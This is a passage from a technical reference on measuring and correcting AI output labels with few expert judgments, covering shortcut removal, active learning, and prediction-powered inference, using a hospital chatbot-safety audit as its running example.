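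Even the usable labels could be poor. In one version, the task was to recognise smiles, and a watermark tended to be bolder on smiling faces. Ten of the 500 unsmiling faces had a bold watermark, but the group meant to contain them had 30 members, only six of which belonged there. With 24 wrong inclusions and four omissions, the labels were 94.4% accurate for unsmiling faces, lower than the 98% accuracy of labelling every watermark faint.

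The table shows accuracy after repair, averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut so that rare groups count as much as common ones. "Projection" is the repair in the formula above. "Penalty" is further training that penalizes sensitivity to v. In both columns, the first figure uses the true shortcut labels and the second uses labels from the clusters.

| Dataset version | Before repair | Projection | Penalty | Counterfactuals |
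|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 78.6% / 76.1% | 79.6% / 86.8% | 94.5% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 85.2% / 76.2% | 92.4% / 90.4% | 91.5% |
| Smiles, symmetric | 51.3% | 65.9% / 64.6% | 68.7% / 57.0% | 79.6% |
| Cancer tissue, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.5% / 76.5% | 75.1% / 75.8% | 75.4% |
| Ovarian follicles | 72.5% | 76.6% / 78.3% | 79.8% / 68.8% | 83.9% |

With cluster labels, projection improved all five models, though sometimes by only a point or so. The penalty made the follicle model worse. Some differences are probably due to chance, because Delzer and Bender usually had only two validation images per rare group to choose the settings with. This may also be why cluster labels sometimes did better than the true ones.

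The counterfactual method, which Bender helped to develop, gave the best result on six of the nine versions, but it doesn't reduce the number of judgments needed. It generates altered images that change the model's output, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. The method produced four altered images for each original, so a set of 1,000 images required about 4,000 judgments. A second model, trained on balanced data, made these judgments in place of an expert.

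### Judging features

The specialist could skip the groups and judge the model's features directly. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this for sparse autoencoder features, using a method called SHIFT. They estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's output, and kept the features with the largest effects. For each of these, they read the passages in which it was most active and the words it made more or less likely. If they judged a feature irrelevant to the task, they set it to zero for every case.

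The test of SHIFT used short professional biographies and a classifier built on a small language model, Pythia-70M. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label just as well as profession did. The classifier could not have learned which of the two to use from more labels of this sort. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

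The researchers judged 67 features and marked 55 as irrelevant, some because they promoted words associated with women. In the table, "agreement with gender" is how often the classifier's output matched the person's gender; chance would be 50%.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
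| Removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

So 67 judgments worked nearly as well as a balanced set of labelled biographies, and the retraining used only the original one-sided data. As a check, Marks and colleagues used the gender labels to pick the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Removing those features gave the same 88.5% accuracy on profession but a lower 62.9% on the worst group. They also tried judging individual neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

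This is the best evidence here that judging one feature can replace labeling many cases, but gender is easy to spot. A feature that responds to "she" and "her" plainly has nothing to do with being a nurse. In the hospital, the specialist might have to tell a feature for "safe dose" from one for "dose that sounds safe to a doctor". Both would be active on nearly the same passages, differing only on those a doctor would get wrong, so judging the feature would be as hard as judging the answers. The specialist may also never see some shortcuts, because the autoencoders missed 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations.

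### How many members should the expert read?

The specialist's verdict on a cluster may not fit every member, and the cluster's purity is the share it does fit. Suppose the specialist reads ten members at random and the verdict fits all of them. If the verdict is wrong for a share p of the cluster, the chance of seeing no exception is (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.26. So at 95% confidence, the verdict could still be wrong for up to about 26% of the cluster. To lower that limit to 5%, the specialist would have to read 59 members without finding an exception, and to lower it to 1%, 299.

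Clusters look better when the aim is to estimate a total for the whole collection. Suppose the 50,000 answers form 20 equal clusters and the specialist reads ten from each, again without finding an exception. Then at most about 1.5% of all the answers differ from their cluster's verdict, which may be accurate enough for some estimates. But 1.5% is about 740 answers, which is a lot when only 1,000 in the collection are dangerous, and most of the 740 could be in a single cluster.

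Rare cases are the most likely to go unnoticed. If 20 of the 2,000 answers in a cluster about a common painkiller recommend an overdose, a specialist who reads ten answers at random has a 90% chance of missing all 20. The specialist would then mark the cluster harmless, and the 20 would join the excluded pool. Reading the most typical answers instead would be worse, because exceptions tend to lie at the edges of a cluster. Judging a feature by the passages where it is most active, as in SHIFT, has the same problem, because the feature may respond to something else when it is weakly active.

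Smaller clusters help, but someone has to choose how many to use. Too many clusters require extra reading. For example, the copyright tag needed two verdicts instead of one because it appeared in two clusters, which did no harm. Too few clusters force a single verdict on cases that need different ones. If the eigengap doesn't clearly indicate how many clusters to use, it is therefore safer to split further, at least when missing a case would have serious consequences.

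Splitting helps only if the representation separates the cases. Marks and colleagues also clustered passages automatically by how Pythia-70M processed them, and two clusters that each seemed to show a single mechanism turned out to be mixtures. In one, the model predicted the next item in a sequence using both general features for what comes next and narrow features that recognised a pattern earlier in the text, such as an A followed by a 3. Someone reading only the passages would probably have given the whole cluster one explanation.

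### Is the explanation the real reason?

A pure cluster can still mislead if its explanations are unfaithful, meaning they do not reflect what produced the outputs. Reading more members would not reveal this, because the explanations could all be wrong in the same way. Anders and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers altered models to produce arbitrary relevance maps while leaving the predictions unchanged. A chatbot's written reasons are probably even less trustworthy than relevance maps, because they are more generated text, while the maps are calculated from the network's own activations.

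How an explanation looks is a poor guide to its usefulness. On the face photos, Delzer and Bender often got clear, readable maps that did not form useful clusters, while rougher maps of the synthetic squares clustered well. Comparing performance with and without a suspected feature can also mislead. In the horse photos, the neural network's recall seemed to depend on whether the picture contained a hurdle, but its relevance maps highlighted the horse and rider in mid-jump.

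A better test is to change the supposed reason and see whether the output changes. Pasting the tag onto the car tested the horse classifier this way, and setting features to zero tested the biography classifier. The hospital could do the same with a cluster of flagged answers where the monitor's stated reason is an excessive dose. The specialist would change the dose to a safe one in a few randomly chosen answers and leave the rest of the text alone. If the monitor still flags them, the dose was not the reason, or not the only one, and the specialist's verdict on that reason should not be applied to the whole cluster.

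## Which cases should the expert label?

So far the specialist has mostly labelled answers drawn at random, and 500 of those contain only about ten dangerous ones. Active learning lets an algorithm choose the cases instead. *PromptAL* (Xiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop, in which a rule picks a batch of unlabelled cases, the expert labels them, and the model trains again on all the labels so far. These steps repeat until the labelling budget runs out. With a good rule, 500 labels can train a better model than 500 random ones would, but the chosen cases no longer represent the whole collection, which matters if the labels are also used for measurement.

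### Rules for choosing

Uncertainty sampling scores every unlabelled case with the current probe and picks those with a probability closest to one half. With more than two classes, it has several versions. The margin version picks the case whose two most likely classes are closest in probability. The entropy version picks the case with the largest −Σ p log p, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly across the classes. With two classes, both versions rank the cases in the same order.

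Coverage sampling, a kind of diversity sampling, picks the unlabelled case farthest from its nearest labelled case, treats it as labelled, and repeats. It does not use the probabilities. The best-known version is CoreSet.

Typical-first sampling selects cases that are similar to many others. The main example is TypiClust, from *Active Learning on a Budget* (Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall, 2022). To choose B new cases when L already have labels, TypiClust divides the collection into L + B clusters, so at least B clusters contain no labelled cases. From each of the B largest clusters without labels, it picks the case with the smallest average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours.

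Relevance-first sampling picks the cases that the probe rates most likely to be positive. Lawyers call it continuous active learning and use it to search large document collections.

Suppose four unlabelled answers have these values:

| Answer | Probability of danger | Distance to nearest labelled answer | Average distance to 20 nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.52 | 3 | 4 |
| Q | 0.10 | 9 | 7 |
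| R | 0.20 | 5 | 1 |
| S | 0.97 | 2 | 3 |

Uncertainty sampling picks P, coverage sampling picks Q, and relevance-first sampling picks S. Typical-first sampling picks R if R belongs to a large cluster with no labeled cases. Hybrids such as BADGE select uncertain cases that differ from one another, so that a batch isn't full of near-copies.

Relevance-first sampling suits a specialist who wants to find dangerous answers. It also supplies the extra positive examples that a probe needs most, though these tend to resemble the ones already found.

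### Ten labels instead of a thousand

In the ideal case, active learning makes almost all the labels unnecessary. Suppose 1,000 answers are ordered by the dose they recommend, and all those above some threshold are dangerous while the rest are harmless. The threshold has 1,001 possible positions. Labelling the middle answer rules out about half of them, and each further label in the middle of the remaining range halves them again. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, ten labels are enough to find the exact threshold. Uncertainty sampling does much the same, because the most doubtful answer lies about halfway between the highest answer known to be harmless and the lowest known to be dangerous. Ten random labels would leave about 170 answers between those two on average, and a hundred would leave about 20.

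One wrong label can ruin the search. Suppose the threshold lies just above answer 700, and the specialist mistakenly labels answer 500 dangerous. The search then continues below 500, where every answer is harmless, and ends at 500. The nine later labels are all correct and consistent with the first, yet about 200 harmless answers are classified as dangerous. If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in ten is 40%. Taking the majority of three specialists' labels at each step lowers this to 7% if they make their mistakes independently, but it requires 30 labels.

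Overlapping classes are a different problem. If answers 401 to 600 are half dangerous and half harmless in no particular order, any threshold misclassifies at least about 100 of them. Uncertainty sampling keeps selecting answers from this range, where each label is close to random and does little to predict the next one. The specialist needs a better representation of these answers.

An unseen cluster is worse, because none of the labels reveals it. Suppose answers 101 to 120 recommend low doses but are dangerous because of a drug interaction. With the threshold at 700, the search labels answer 500, then 750, and then narrows in on the threshold, so it never labels anything below 500. The model ends up classifying all 20 as harmless with complete confidence. Labeling 100 answers at random would have had an 88% chance of including at least one of them.

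### When does choosing beat chance?

Hacohen and colleagues argued that small and large budgets call for opposite rules. In one of their examples, 80% of cases lie in an easy region and 20% in a region where each label teaches a tenth as much. With m labels spread in proportion, the error is

0.8 e^(−0.8m) + 0.2 e^(−0.02m).

An extra label reduces the error at a rate of 0.8 e^(−0.8m) in the easy region and 0.02 e^(−0.02m) in the hard region. At m = 0, the rate is 40 times as high in the easy region. The two rates are equal at m ≈ 4.7, and after that an extra label reduces the error more in the hard region. The example predicts a crossover, but its units are arbitrary, so 4.7 is not an estimate of where the crossover would fall in a real task.

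Their experiments on photographs fitted the prediction for small budgets. When each round added between one and ten labels per class, the uncertainty and coverage rules did no better than random choice, and sometimes did worse, while TypiClust did much better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, TypiClust chose ten images to label. With those labels, a method that also learns from unlabelled images reached 93.2% accuracy, a 39.4% improvement over random selection. Choosing the most uncertain images did even worse when the uncertainty came from a network trained on every label in the dataset, so bad estimates of uncertainty were not the main reason the uncertainty rules failed.

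Rauch, Wirth and colleagues (2025) trained logistic probes on fixed embeddings from seven language models across ten text tasks in *No Free Lunch in Active Learning*, the closest match to the hospital's situation. TypiClust was most often the best way to choose the starting set up to about 250–300 labels, after which random choice caught up. The gain over random choice depended on the task. It lasted beyond 500 labels on a task with 77 kinds of banking question and a good embedding, but was marginal even at 50 labels on a two-class task. CoreSet did worse than random choice, probably because the cases farthest from everything else are often just odd.

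Uncertainty-based rules did better in later rounds. The margin rule came first in over 35% of comparisons, and entropy and BADGE in about 20% each. But margin won mostly on easy tasks and rarely on hard ones. TypiClust's early lead usually disappeared within five to ten rounds. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) offers SelectAL, a procedure for deciding which kind of rule suits a given budget.

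Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) found less benefit from active selection in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* They trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments, starting with 30 labels and adding 50 in each of ten rounds. None of four active rules reliably beat random choice, whether the labels came from people or from language models. Entropy had the best average over the rounds in 11 of 12 comparisons, but by a small margin. With human labels, its final macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the two classes) was 0.2 to 2.6 points higher than random choice's, depending on the classifier.

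This comparison may understate how much active learning could help the hospital. A language model had already cut the collection from about 278,000 comments to 26,000 on immigration, and the researchers had enriched the human-labelled part with likely positives. Much of the search for useful cases was therefore done before the active rules started, whereas more of it would remain in a raw collection with 2% positives.

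The same study also gives a reason to doubt that the budget should go to training labels at all. Labelling nearly 25,000 comments with GPT-5.2 cost about $29, and three of four classifiers did better when trained on those labels than on all 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. But the human labels came from crowdworkers, and a general-purpose model may be a weaker substitute for a medical specialist.

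Results are just as mixed when language models extract or generate text. *ALLabel* (2025) chose 10 to 60 examples for a language model that extracts names and terms from scientific text, and beat random choice by 5–6% on average. On a trivia dataset, *ATGen* (2025) needed labels for 4% of the data to do as well as random choice did with over 12%. But for summarisation, *Loss-Based Active Learning for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2026) found that the advantage over random choice shrank as the number of labels grew. In one setup, random choice reached 90% of full-data performance with 1,600 labels, before any active rule did.

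With 500 labels, a reasonable plan is to start with typical cases and move to uncertain ones after the first couple of hundred. The specialist should expect a modest gain from this, and on some tasks none.

### Can activations show which cases are useful?

*Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning* (Osman, Merrett and Middleton, 2026) reports a negative result for one version of picking useful cases directly from a model's activations, without first training a probe. The approach might be expected to work because activations carry so much information about a case. The cases in this study were in-context examples, which are solved examples placed in a prompt to show the model what to do.

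One study placed each of about 1,000 candidate examples per dataset, alone, before every test question. For each prompt, it reduced the activations at every layer to a single statistic: the mean size, variance, skewness, kurtosis (how heavy the tails are) or largest value. It then averaged the statistic over layers and questions and compared the result with how often the model answered correctly after seeing that example. Across three question-answering datasets and one mathematics dataset, the rank correlation was never stronger than 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none. On one science dataset, choosing the example with the highest, middle or lowest value of a statistic never found the best example.

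This does not test uncertainty sampling with a trained probe. The variance or maximum of the activations mixes all their features, whereas a probe uses labels to find the direction that matters for the expert's question. An example's usefulness in a prompt also differs from its usefulness for training a probe. Osman and colleagues recommend model uncertainty as a more reliable way to choose examples, and suggest sparse autoencoders for separating the mixed features.

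### Correcting for the choice

Actively chosen labels give a biased estimate of the overall error rate, because the selection rule is designed to pick cases where the model does badly. Suppose a model has labelled 1,000 answers. It has low confidence in 100 of these labels, of which 30 are wrong, and high confidence in the other 900, of which 18 are wrong. The true error rate is 48 in 1,000, or 4.8%.

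The specialist has time for 100 labels. The rule selects each unsure answer with a one-in-two chance and each confident answer with a one-in-18 chance, so the specialist sees about 50 of each. On average, 15 of the unsure answers and one of the confident answers they label are wrong. The error rate among the labelled answers is therefore 16%, more than three times the true rate.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by weighting each labelled case by 1 divided by its chance of selection. An error among the unsure answers counts as two errors, and one among the confident answers counts as 18. The estimate is 15 × 2 + 1 × 18 = 48 errors, which matches the true count. The method works only if cases are selected at random with known probabilities. A rule that always takes the most uncertain answers gives the rest a zero probability of selection, and weighting can't correct for leaving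 them out.

Large weights also make the estimate less stable. If the specialist had found two errors among the confident answers instead of one, the estimate would have risen from 4.8% to 6.6%. The table shows the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) for four ways to allocate 100 labels.

| Chance of labelling an unsure answer | Chance of labelling a confident answer | Standard error |
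|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.1 points |
| 50% | 5.6% | 1.8 points |
| 30% | 7.8% | 1.7 points |
| 91% | 1% | 4.2 points |

Moderately favoring unsure answers works better than choosing at random, but strongly favoring them is twice as bad as random choice. In the last row, each error among the confident answers counts as 100, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the specialist happens to see one.

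### Active statistical inference

Active statistical inference uses the same weights to estimate quantities such as the share of dangerous answers. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine the model's labels with the expert's as follows:

estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ [ fᵢ + (Yᵢ − fᵢ) ξᵢ/πᵢ ]

For case i, fᵢ is the model's label, Yᵢ is the expert's label, and πᵢ is the chance that the expert labels the case. ξᵢ is 1 if the expert labeled it and 0 otherwise. The first part of the estimate is the rate according to the model, and the second is a weighted correction for the model's mistakes. As long as no πᵢ is zero, the estimate is right on average even if the model is bad, though a bad model makes it less precise.

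The choice of cases affects the variance through the average of (Yᵢ − fᵢ)² (1/πᵢ − 1). This is smallest when πᵢ is proportional to the model's typical error, measured as the square root of the expected squared error. In the example, the ratio of selection probabilities is √0.30 to √0.02, or 3.9 to 1, which gives the third row of the table. In practice nobody knows these error rates, so the method uses the model's own uncertainty instead and mixes in some uniform random selection in case that uncertainty is wrong.

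Zrnic and Candès compared the number of labels needed for an equally narrow confidence interval.

| Quantity | Labels saved against using expert labels alone | Labels saved against random choice with the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | over 85% | about 25% |
| Approval of Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| Relationship between age and income in California | about 80% | over 60% |
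| Link between two properties of proteins | over 75% | 20–25% |

Most of the reduction in labels shown in the first column comes from using the model's predictions, even with randomly chosen cases. If the Biden estimate would take 1,000 cases with expert labels alone, it takes about 200 with predictions and random choice, and about 150 with predictions and active choice. The survey and income models had also trained on half of the available data, far more than a hospital with 500 labels could provide.

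With a model trained on only ten survey responses, active choice could do worse than random choice. Retraining the model after every 100 new responses fixed this, and active choice then needed 30–35% fewer labels than random choice. But the random-choice baseline kept using the original ten-response model, so the comparison mixes the benefit of choosing with the benefit of retraining.

In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) reran the published code on the same survey with different amounts of uniform selection. Fully uniform selection gave slightly narrower intervals than the default half-and-half mixture, and on three other datasets it was about as good and often better. Retraining therefore probably accounts for most of the earlier saving.

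Overconfidence causes the worst failures, as in the last row of the 100-label example. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found that choosing texts by GPT-4o's stated confidence often led to wide intervals. Their method estimates how reliable the uncertainty scores are, allows for error in that estimate, and moves the selection towards uniform sampling accordingly. Across their survey, census and text tasks, the method was essentially never worse than random or ordinary active sampling.

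More recent papers report label savings of about a fifth. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a smaller language model to decide which test questions to label for a larger one, and needed 22.9% fewer labels on average than random choice. On one benchmark, it needed 144 labels instead of 200. On a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers, the method in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) needed about 870 human labels, compared with 1,100 for the best competing method. Its intervals stay valid even if the researcher checks the result after every label and stops as soon as it is precise enough. The method gives every case a minimum chance of selection and selects uniformly until it has at least 30 labels.

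A saving of 23% would let the hospital estimate the share of dangerous answers as precisely with 385 chosen labels as with 500 random ones, given the same model's predictions. That is worth having if the uncertainty scores are good, but random choice is safer if nobody has checked them.

### Dangerous answers that look safe to the model

Active learning has a cold-start problem, because uncertainty sampling needs a model and there isn't one before the first labels. *Active Few-Shot Learning for Text Classification* (2025) therefore allows only random or representative sampling in the first round. A random start can easily fail when positives are rare. Fifty random answers from the hospital have a 36% chance of containing no dangerous ones, which would leave no positive examples for training a probe. *LAUD* (2025) starts from an off-the-shelf language model instead. The specialist could similarly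 ask a model whether each answer is dangerous and use its replies to choose the first batch.

However, a model used to choose cases has its own blind spots. A rule based on the model's uncertainty can't find a class of cases that the model confidently misclassifies, except by accident. Suppose the model gives every dangerous drug interaction a 1% probability of danger. Uncertainty sampling skips these interactions because their probabilities are far from 50%, and relevance-first sampling skips them because they are at the bottom of the list. More rounds of labeling don't help, since the new labels all go to other cases.

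Sending only low-confidence cases to a person would miss the classifier's confident mistakes, which are common enough to matter. In the TikTok study, a classifier trained on human labels made 2–14% of its errors with over 90% confidence. The share was 11–30% with labels from GPT-5.2 and 21–39% with labels from Qwen3.5, an open model.

Some of the labels should therefore go to cases chosen at random, regardless of what the model predicts, although this is a slow way to find something rare. If 100 of the 50,000 answers contain the overlooked interaction, 100 random labels have an 18% chance of including at least one of them, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 1,500 labels. Typical-first sampling can be quicker if the embedding places the 100 close together. Choosing 500 cases from scratch means making 500 clusters that average 100 answers each, so the 100 could well form their own cluster.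 If they are scattered among harmless answers, the specialist has to rely on the random labels.

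## How can the errors of propagation be measured?

The specialist can measure how often propagation is wrong by labelling a random audit sample and never using those labels for training, although labelling random cases is a slow way to find an overlooked kind of danger. An audit sample from the whole collection can correct an estimated rate. To find out how many dangerous answers propagation has missed, the specialist needs a separate sample from the excluded pool, usually a much larger one.

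### Where the errors come from

Some propagated labels are wrong because the expert label behind them is wrong. Others are wrong because the boundary between the classes is in the wrong place, as it was when a probe picked up text length along with danger. Propagation also fails on cases unlike anything in the seed set, where a score is little more than a guess. Two qualified experts may also label the same answer differently, so no propagated label can match both.

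These causes need different remedies. If the specialist relabels part of the seed set without seeing the first labels, the changes show how reliable the seed labels are. Errors near the cutoff suggest a misplaced boundary, and more labels there should help. Errors far from every seed case call for new seed cases. To measure disagreement between experts, a second expert should relabel a random part of the audit sample, including cases where propagation and the first expert agreed, because rechecking only their disagreements can raise propagation's measured accuracy but cannot lower it.

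Errors with a common cause do not average out. Suppose each of 100 seed labels spreads to 100 answers, and each seed label has a 5% chance of being wrong. About 500 of the 10,000 propagated labels will be wrong, in blocks of 100. The standard deviation of the error rate is √(0.05 × 0.95/100), or 2.2 percentage points, the same as for 100 labels with independent errors. If errors in the 10,000 labels were independent, it would be 0.2 points. Spreading each seed label to 1,000 answers instead of 100 would leave the standard deviation at 2.2 points.

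In general, if each label's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation c, the average error over N labels has variance

(σ²/N) · [1 + (N − 1)c].

As N grows, this approaches cσ² instead of zero. A misplaced boundary does even more harm because it can bias the whole estimate in one direction, and it can't be detected from the propagated labels alone.

Language models that judge other models' outputs cause the same problem. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists systematic errors such as sensitivity to prompt wording, and notes that most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's output as the truth or apply rough corrections.

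### Correcting a rate with 200 expert labels

Suppose the hospital wants to know what share of its chatbot's answers leave out a warning a doctor would have given. Propagation labels 10,000 answers and marks 30% of them as lacking a warning. The specialist then labels another 200 random answers as an audit sample.

| | Propagation: warning missing | Propagation: complete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
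| Specialist: warning missing | 36 | 8 | 44 |
| Specialist: complete | 20 | 136 | 156 |
| Total | 56 | 144 | 200 |

The specialist finds a missing warning in 22% of these answers, while propagation labels 28% as missing one. Propagation therefore overstates the rate by about 6 points. Subtracting this from the 30% estimate gives a corrected estimate of 24%.

This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for means, medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. Survey statisticians have long known the version for means as the difference estimator. Again let f be a propagated label and Y an expert label, here each 1 or 0, with N unaudited cases and n audited ones. The estimate is

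(average of f over the N cases) − (average of f − Y over the n cases).

On average, f has the same value in both samples, so it cancels and leaves the average of Y. This holds however bad the propagated labels are, as long as the audit sample is a random draw from the same population and was not used to produce f. The second condition is easy to violate. If an audited answer is also in the seed set, a rule that copies the nearest label will return the specialist's own label for it, so the measured error and the correction will both be zero.

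The 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the estimate by

1.96 · √[var(f − Y)/n + var(f)/N].

In the audit sample, f − Y is +1 for the 20 false positives, −1 for the 8 false negatives and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 28/200 − 0.06² = 0.136. The resulting interval is 24% ± 5.2 points. The 200 expert labels alone give 22% ± 5.7 points, so adding 10,000 propagated labels narrows the interval only slightly. Treating the propagated labels as true would give 30% ± 0.9 points, which excludes both of the better estimates.

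### How much to trust the predictions

Subtracting the full difference is not always best. If propagated labels are mostly noise, the correction adds more variance than the predictions remove, and the specialist would do better to ignore them. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore gave the predictions a weight λ:

estimate = (average of Y over n) + λ · [(average of f over N) − (average of f over n)].

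With λ = 0 this uses the expert labels alone, and with λ = 1 it is the earlier estimate. The bracket is zero on average, so any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate. Its variance is

var(Y)/n − 2λ · cov(Y, f)/n + λ² · var(f) · (1/n + 1/N).

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight:

λ = cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) · var(f)].

In the example, the specialist and propagation mark the same 36 of 200 answers, or 18%, so the covariance is 0.18 − 0.22 × 0.28 = 0.118. The variance of f is about 0.21 and n/N is 0.02, which makes λ about 0.55. The tuned estimate is 22% + 0.55 × (30% − 28%) = 23.1%.

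| Method | Estimate | 95% margin | Worth in expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 22% | ±5.7 points | 200 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 24% | ±5.2 points | 244 |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | 23.1% | ±4.5 points | about 330 |

In large samples, the tuned estimate is at least as precise as one from expert labels alone. In small samples, both λ and the correction have to be estimated from the audit, and the interval formula relies on a normal approximation. If 2% of cases are positive, an audit of 200 cases contains about four positives, which is too few for that approximation.

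One can also correct a rate by using the two kinds of error separately, a method that goes back to Rogan and Gladen (1978). In the audit, propagation found 36 of 44 missing warnings (81.8%) and wrongly marked 20 of 156 complete answers (12.8%). With these error rates, a true rate of 24.9% would produce the observed 30%, since (0.30 − 0.128)/(0.818 − 0.128) = 0.249. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* builds a statistical model on the same two error rates and allows them to differ between parts of the collection. The correction can be useful if warnings were missing more or less often in the month of the audit, but only if the two error rates have stayed the same since.

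### Why is 86% agreement worth so little?

Substituting the best λ into the variance formula gives

[var(Y)/n] · [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)],

where ρ is the correlation between expert labels and propagated labels. With unlimited propagated labels, N drops out, and the estimate is as precise as one from

n/(1 − ρ²)

expert labels. This number is the effective sample size. In the example, ρ² is about 0.41, so the limit is 336. The hospital already gets about 330 with 10,000 propagated labels, and a million more would add almost nothing.

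The propagated labels match the specialist's on 172 of the 200 answers, or 86%, but this figure includes easy matches on the more common label. Suppose 2% of answers are dangerous, and someone marks 2% of them as dangerous at random. These random labels match the specialist's 96% of the time and give the right overall rate, but their correlation with the specialist's labels is zero, so they add nothing to an audit.

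For positively correlated labels, ρ² is at most precision times recall, and it is close to that product when positives are rare. The propagation at the start of this reference found dangerous answers with 53% precision, 80% recall and 98.2% accuracy. Its ρ² is 0.42, so combining it with 500 audit labels would give an estimate about as precise as 850 audit labels alone, and would narrow the margin on the 2% rate from 1.2 points to 0.9. With the high-stakes probe that found 43% of positives with 1% false alarms, 500 labels would be equivalent to only about 620. Making them equivalent to 2,500 would require a ρ² of 0.8, which for a rare label takes precision and recall of about 90% each.

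Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use the same quantity to choose between automatic metrics for machine translation. They want to find out which of two translation systems is better and by how much. For each source text, they calculate how much the two systems differ in human score and in metric score. The squared correlation between these differences is roughly the share of human annotation that the metric saves. The Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio is the average of this squared correlation over all pairs of systems. With a ratio of 0.4, a comparison needs about 40% fewer human-scored texts to reach the same precision.

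Across six translation datasets, this ratio separated good metrics from bad ones more clearly, and ranked them more stably, than the usual measures of how well a metric agrees with people. Because the ratio squares the correlation, a metric that is consistently wrong also scores well. This is appropriate if an audit follows, since λ can be negative, but without an audit such a metric would give badly wrong results. The hospital would therefore compare several propagation rules by their correlation with a pilot set of expert labels, choose one, and then draw a new audit sample for it.

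### The factor-of-two limit

Many evaluations use a language model as the judge, with a few expert labels to correct it. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this method can at most double the effective number of expert labels when the judge is no better at judging than the evaluated model is at its task. The proof assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, and that the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. Under these assumptions, ρ² is at most one half, so 1/(1 − ρ²) is at most 2.

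The condition helps to explain the result. If the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the evaluated model, at least half of the answers the judge marks as wrong are right. Its precision in finding wrong answers is therefore at most 50%, which limits ρ² to one half even if its recall is perfect.

The theorem also applies to safety tests. If 98% of the chatbot's answers are harmless, any propagation that is less than 98% accurate can at most double the value of an audit. When harmful answers are rare, even a labeller that seems excellent can be subject to this limit. The limit also applies to crowdworkers if they are less reliable than the model whose work they check.

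The theorem assumes that the audited cases are a uniform random sample, that the estimate is unbiased, and that the correction uses only the two sets of labels, not the content of the cases. The gain can exceed a factor of two if judging is easier than the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model raises the ceiling to four, and a specialised judge with plenty of training data might achieve this. Sampling separately within groups of cases can also help, although Dorner and colleagues found that at the frontier this rarely brought more than a doubling over ordinary sampling by group. The theorem also does not cover active selection with known probabilities.

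The gains in their experiments were mostly smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot replies, GPT-4 agreed with the experts about 85% of the time, but the factor was always below 2. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a yes or no helped consistently. With Llama-3.1-405B as the judge, the factor then slightly exceeded 2 for a model that was 5% less accurate, but it stayed below 2 for a stronger one. The hospital should therefore use its propagated scores in the correction, not just the labels produced by the cutoff.

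Using uncorrected labels to compare models is riskier than using them to estimate a single rate. Suppose a judge is right on 84% of yes-or-no questions, and two better models have accuracies of 90% and 95%. Both models are right wherever the judge is right, and where the judge is wrong, a model matches it only by being wrong too. The first model therefore matches the judge on 84% + 10% = 94% of questions and the second on 84% + 5% = 89%, so the better model gets the lower score. If the hospital used an old monitor to choose between two new chatbots, it could make the wrong choice in the same way, and more unaudited answers would make the hospital more confident in that choice.

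### Training and correcting with the same labels

So far the audit labels have been separate from the seed set, which is expensive if the specialist has time for only 500 labels in all. Using 300 for training and 200 for the audit weakens both. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a way to use every label for both purposes. The method divides the 500 labels into, say, ten groups of 50 and trains ten probes, each on the 450 labels outside one group. Each probe then labels the group it has not seen, as well as all the unjudged answers. The estimate is

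(average of all ten probes' labels on the unjudged cases) − (average of f − Y over the 500 judged cases),

where f for a judged case comes from the one probe that did not train on it. No label ever checks a probe that it helped to train, so the estimate remains unbiased.

Zrnic and Candès tested cross-prediction by estimating the share of the Amazon rainforest lost between 2000 and 2015. They had satellite images of the whole region and used between 319 and 957 labels that researchers had collected through field visits. Cross-prediction gave narrower confidence intervals than either splitting the labels between training and correction or using the field labels alone. Its intervals also varied less between random selections of labelled land.

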